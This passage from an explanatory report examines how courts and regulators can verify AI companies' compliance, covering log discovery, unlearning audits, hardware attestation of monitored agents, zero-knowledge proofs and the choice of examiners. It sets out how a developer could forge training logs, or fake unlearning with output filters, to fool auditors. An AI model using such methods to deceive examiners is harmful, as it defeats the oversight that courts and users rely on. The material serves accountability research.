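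Handing over chat logs intrudes heavily on users' privacy. In the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. By that figure, about 2,000 were relevant. Removing names does not always hide who is writing, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families. A court could instead have the examiner search the logs on the company's own servers and take away only the matching passages.

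### What the weights can reveal

An examiner with white-box access, which includes the weights, can calculate the probability that the model will produce a given text without prompting it repeatedly. If a lyric has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a 90% probability, the chance of the whole lyric is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. An outsider would need about 113,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The examiner can also train the model to stop refusing, or check whether brief training on unrelated text makes it produce the lyric again.

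Such tests can prove that a lyric is still in the weights, which matters if a court treats memorised lyrics as an unlawful copy. They cannot measure the violation rate of the whole service, because they don't cover the filters and classifiers outside the model.

A model's weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, so examiners will usually have to work on the company's machines and depend on the company. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased a week of the legal team's work from a machine set aside for searching the training data. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

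### Why weights cannot prove that data was never used

If a model recites a long passage, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove from the final weights that a passage was not in the training data.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the software takes a batch of b examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

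w_(t+1) = w_t − η × (1/b) × Σ g(w_t, x_i)

Here w_t is the set of weights at step t, η is the step size, and g(w_t, x_i) is the gradient for example x_i, which gives the direction and size of its effect. The update uses only the average gradient, and different batches can have the same average. If gradients were single numbers, a batch with gradients 2 and 4 would have the same average as a batch with 1 and 5. A developer could therefore arrive at the same weights with or without a particular example, and no one could tell from the weights alone which had happened.

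A court might also ask for the training log, which lists the batch and the saved weights for every step. The examiner repeats each step and accepts it if the result is within a small tolerance of the saved weights, since different chips round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues describe how a company that had removed nothing could forge this log:

1. It finds every step whose batch contained the example it was supposed to remove.
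2. For each of these steps, it draws many random batches from the remaining data.
3. It picks the batch that comes closest to producing the same weights, and writes that batch into the log.

The company keeps its old model, and its log now shows a training run without the example. The researchers tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With 1,000 examples per batch, the weights from the forged steps differed from the saved weights by about 0.000001. When the replacements came from a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below 0.0001. Larger batches made forging easier. The researchers also proved that, at any tolerance above zero, forgeable datasets exist for this kind of training. They conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if it designed that procedure for outside scrutiny.

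Later papers question how practical the forgery is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors from existing attacks are often several orders of magnitude larger than those from honest recomputation, so a strict examiner would notice them. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a randomly chosen example will almost never work as a substitute, but a forger may be able to craft one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines a cryptographic proof of unlearning with defences against two known forging methods.

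These replies make detailed logs more credible, but they don't make the final weights alone better evidence. Checking a whole log means repeating the entire training run, although an examiner could repeat a random selection of steps instead. Even a genuine log can show that the company left out one file even if 200 other copies of the same lyric stayed in the data.

The problem matters most for orders like Everalbum's, which depend on what data went into a model.

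Some developers build the audit in before training. Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, train an add-on for an image model with many settings, each of which makes the model forget something different. A secret matrix C, which they call a passport, selects the setting:

change to the weights = B × C × A

Before release, the developer splits C into two factors and merges them into A and B, so the published add-on looks ordinary. An authority that holds the original A and B can recover C and check which setting the developer installed. This check does not show that the forgotten material is gone, because a different passport would make the model recognise it again. The developer also has to prepare for possible deletions in advance, and the researchers tested the method only on small image datasets.

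### Comparing the old model with the new one

Tiwary and colleagues propose a simpler kind of evidence, a statistic for how much less likely the new model is than the old one to give the forgotten answer. For an answer of T tokens, the gap is

G = (1/T) × Σ [log P_old(token) − log P_new(token)]

If unlearning cuts the probability of every token from 50% to 0.5%, G is about 4.6. For material the model should keep, G should stay near zero. The researchers score each unlearning method by the probability that a random forgotten answer has a larger G than a random retained one. A score of 1 means G separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

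They tested the eleven methods whose forgetting and retention scores appeared earlier. The table shows audit scores for five of them, again from the TOFU test with 10% of the authors forgotten.

| Method | TOFU | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
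| RMU | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

RMU's low score on books is probably due to the damage described earlier, which affected the forget set and the retain set alike.

The main limitation is that the provider holds both models and computes the statistic, so an outsider has to trust the number it reports. The provider can also choose among four versions of the gap, and the researchers report the best version for each method. This choice can greatly change the score. In one experiment, gradient ascent with a retain set scored 1.0 on three versions and 0.0 on the fourth.

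A provider can also train for a high score. The researchers' method trains the new model until forgotten answers have a gap of at least 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before. Their full system raised the average score on books from 0.81 to 0.99. But the gap is measured on one exact answer, so the model might still give the same fact in other words. Also, the model being scored only checks the old model's drafts in their system.

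An independent examiner could compute the gap instead, but would need both models. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights might use the gap to extract the deleted data, so giving an examiner both models creates a privacy risk.

### Changing the answers and leaving the model alone

A provider can also fake unlearning by changing only the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions for image classifiers. For requests to forget a whole category, such as one person's face, they retrained only the model's last layer so that its answers about that category looked confused. For requests to forget individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and used software that recognised the listed pictures and returned the kind of answer the model gives for pictures it has never seen.

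Three tests that examine only outputs accepted these fakes in 97.0% of cases for categories and 97.7% for individual pictures.

Zhou and colleagues then designed a test that compares the internal states of the old and new models. It measures which units respond to a forgotten picture, how far the internal state has moved, which other pictures now produce the most similar states, and how well the picture still fits with others of its category. The test accepts the unlearning only if at least two of these measures change more for the forgotten picture than for similar pictures the model should keep. It accepted genuine unlearning in 98.9% of cases for categories and 94.9% for individual pictures, and rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

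Incomplete unlearning is harder to detect. When the developer carried out only three quarters of a request, the result still passed the test 84% of the time for categories and 65% of the time for individual pictures. Nobody appears to have tried this test on a chatbot yet.

If a court order prohibits a model from producing certain outputs, the company may be able to comply with a filter, which is software that recognises the listed items and changes the answer. It is deceptive, however, for the company to claim that it removed the material from the model when it only added a filter.

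### Attestation by secure hardware

The test by Zhou and colleagues relies on the company handing over the model it uses. A company could give the examiner a properly unlearned model and keep serving the old one. Attestation addresses this problem with a signed technical statement that a particular program or model ran.

Secure hardware encrypts the memory of a running program so that other software on the machine cannot read it. The chip computes a hash of what it loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer certifies. An examiner who has tested a model and recorded its hash can check whether a remote server loaded the same model, without seeing the weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so every update needs a new examination.

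Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, apply this to AI agents that regulators want to observe before release. Their system works in four steps:

1. A planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls and the rules that apply to them.
2. Another model carries out the task, and a monitor compares each tool call with the list before allowing it. When a call would disclose personal data, a judge model decides whether privacy law permits it.
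3. The monitor records every call and verdict in a hash chain.
4. The secure hardware signs a summary of the chain, so any regulator can detect a later change or omission.

The researchers ran KNOX on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, using open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, and KNOX's steps together added less than 1% to the running time. Running a model on secure hardware adds as much as another 7%, according to earlier benchmarks that Duddu and colleagues cite.

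Attestation proves which process ran, but it does not prove that prohibited outputs are absent. KNOX's monitor blocked every tool call that broke a fixed rule, although its judge made mistakes about privacy law. The monitor blocked only 81.8% of the unlawful disclosures when Gemma 3 12B carried out the tasks, compared with all of them for the other two models. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The hardware would still sign an accurate record of each wrong verdict.

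A company could also run attested machines for the examiner and unattested ones for its customers. To prevent this, a court could require a signature with every reply, so that testers can check the signature from ordinary accounts.

The hardware can fail too. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and they note that researchers have recently extracted secrets by tapping its memory. This is a serious gap for court orders, because the company under examination may own the machines. The paper also leaves open how to stop timing and other side effects of a computation from revealing secrets.

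### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a reply came from a particular model without relying on a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that those weights produced a given reply. The examiner learns nothing else about the weights, but needs to see the request and the reply to know what the proof covers.

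These proofs take far more computing than hardware attestation. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes per proof and one pass per reply, a chip could prove 96 replies a day, so a service with 50,000 relevant requests a day would need about 520 chips. Researchers have since built faster systems.

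An examiner can demand proofs for a random sample of replies instead of all of them. Suppose the company secretly uses another model for 10% of its replies. If the examiner picks 50 past replies at random and demands a proof for each, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 99.5%. At zkLLM's speed, one chip would produce the 50 proofs in half a day.

A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit as attestation. It can prove that the approved model generated a reply, but the reply can still contain banned lyrics.

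### Who examines the evidence

Few judges can run such tests, so a court or regulator has to find someone who can. The table compares the main kinds of examiner.

| Examiner | Access | Skill | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special master | Whatever the court orders | Usually law | The judge | The parties, as the judge decides |
| Court-appointed monitor | Staff and records within the order's scope | Usually law and compliance | The judge | Usually the company |
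| Microsoft's technical committee | Source code, staff, documents and systems | Software design | Both sides | Microsoft |
| FTC assessor | Records and tests of the company's controls | Privacy and security auditing | The company, often with FTC approval | The company |
| European Commission | Documents, the model and source code | Its own staff and outside experts | Set by law | The public |
| Auditors hired under the US accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | The company | The company |

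American federal courts appoint special masters for work that a judge cannot handle promptly. Masters must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as judges unless the parties agree otherwise. A master could settle disputes about which logs a company must produce, but would usually need a technical expert to test a model.

A monitor watches a company over a longer period. In 2013 a federal judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and to his requests for interviews with senior executives. An appeals court let him continue, but stressed that he was to assess Apple's compliance programme, not investigate the company in general. An order against an AI company should therefore name the logs, weights and tests that a monitor may use.

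The committee in the Microsoft antitrust case had more suitable skills. The 2002 judgment required Microsoft to disclose technical information so that other companies' software could work with Windows, and it set up a committee of three software experts. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year was ineligible. Members could read source code, question employees and inspect systems. The committee helped uncover so many faults in Microsoft's technical documentation that the court extended parts of the judgment, which expired in 2011. However, the judgment barred using the committee's findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings. A similar committee for an AI company would be much stronger if the court could rely on its measurements.

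FTC orders often require a company to hire an outside assessor, who reports every two years. These assessments can fail. Facebook's assessor, PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively between 2015 and 2017, although Facebook had learned in that period that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained millions of users' data. The FTC's 2019 settlement let the agency approve and remove the assessor, and required the assessor to test the controls independently instead of relying mainly on management's word.

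Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not depend on the company for funding, but it enforces the Act, not national court orders. It could examine whether a provider has a proper copyright policy, for example, but GEMA would still have to ask a German court to punish a breach of the Munich order.

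The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments from September. It is not clear whether the auditors will see weights or user logs, or publish what they find. CAISI's tests of Fable 5 show why publication matters, since the public knows the result only through Anthropic.

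In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving evaluators closer access by embedding them in AI companies. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. An embedded evaluator could watch changes as engineers make them, but a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Perez therefore wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system.

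Even a skilled and independent auditor may not notice a breach of a narrow order, because someone reviewing a company's general safety controls has no particular reason to ask the model for the lyrics of nine German songs. The court would have to give the auditor the order, the protected texts and a required set of tests, and have the results sent to the claimant as well as the company.
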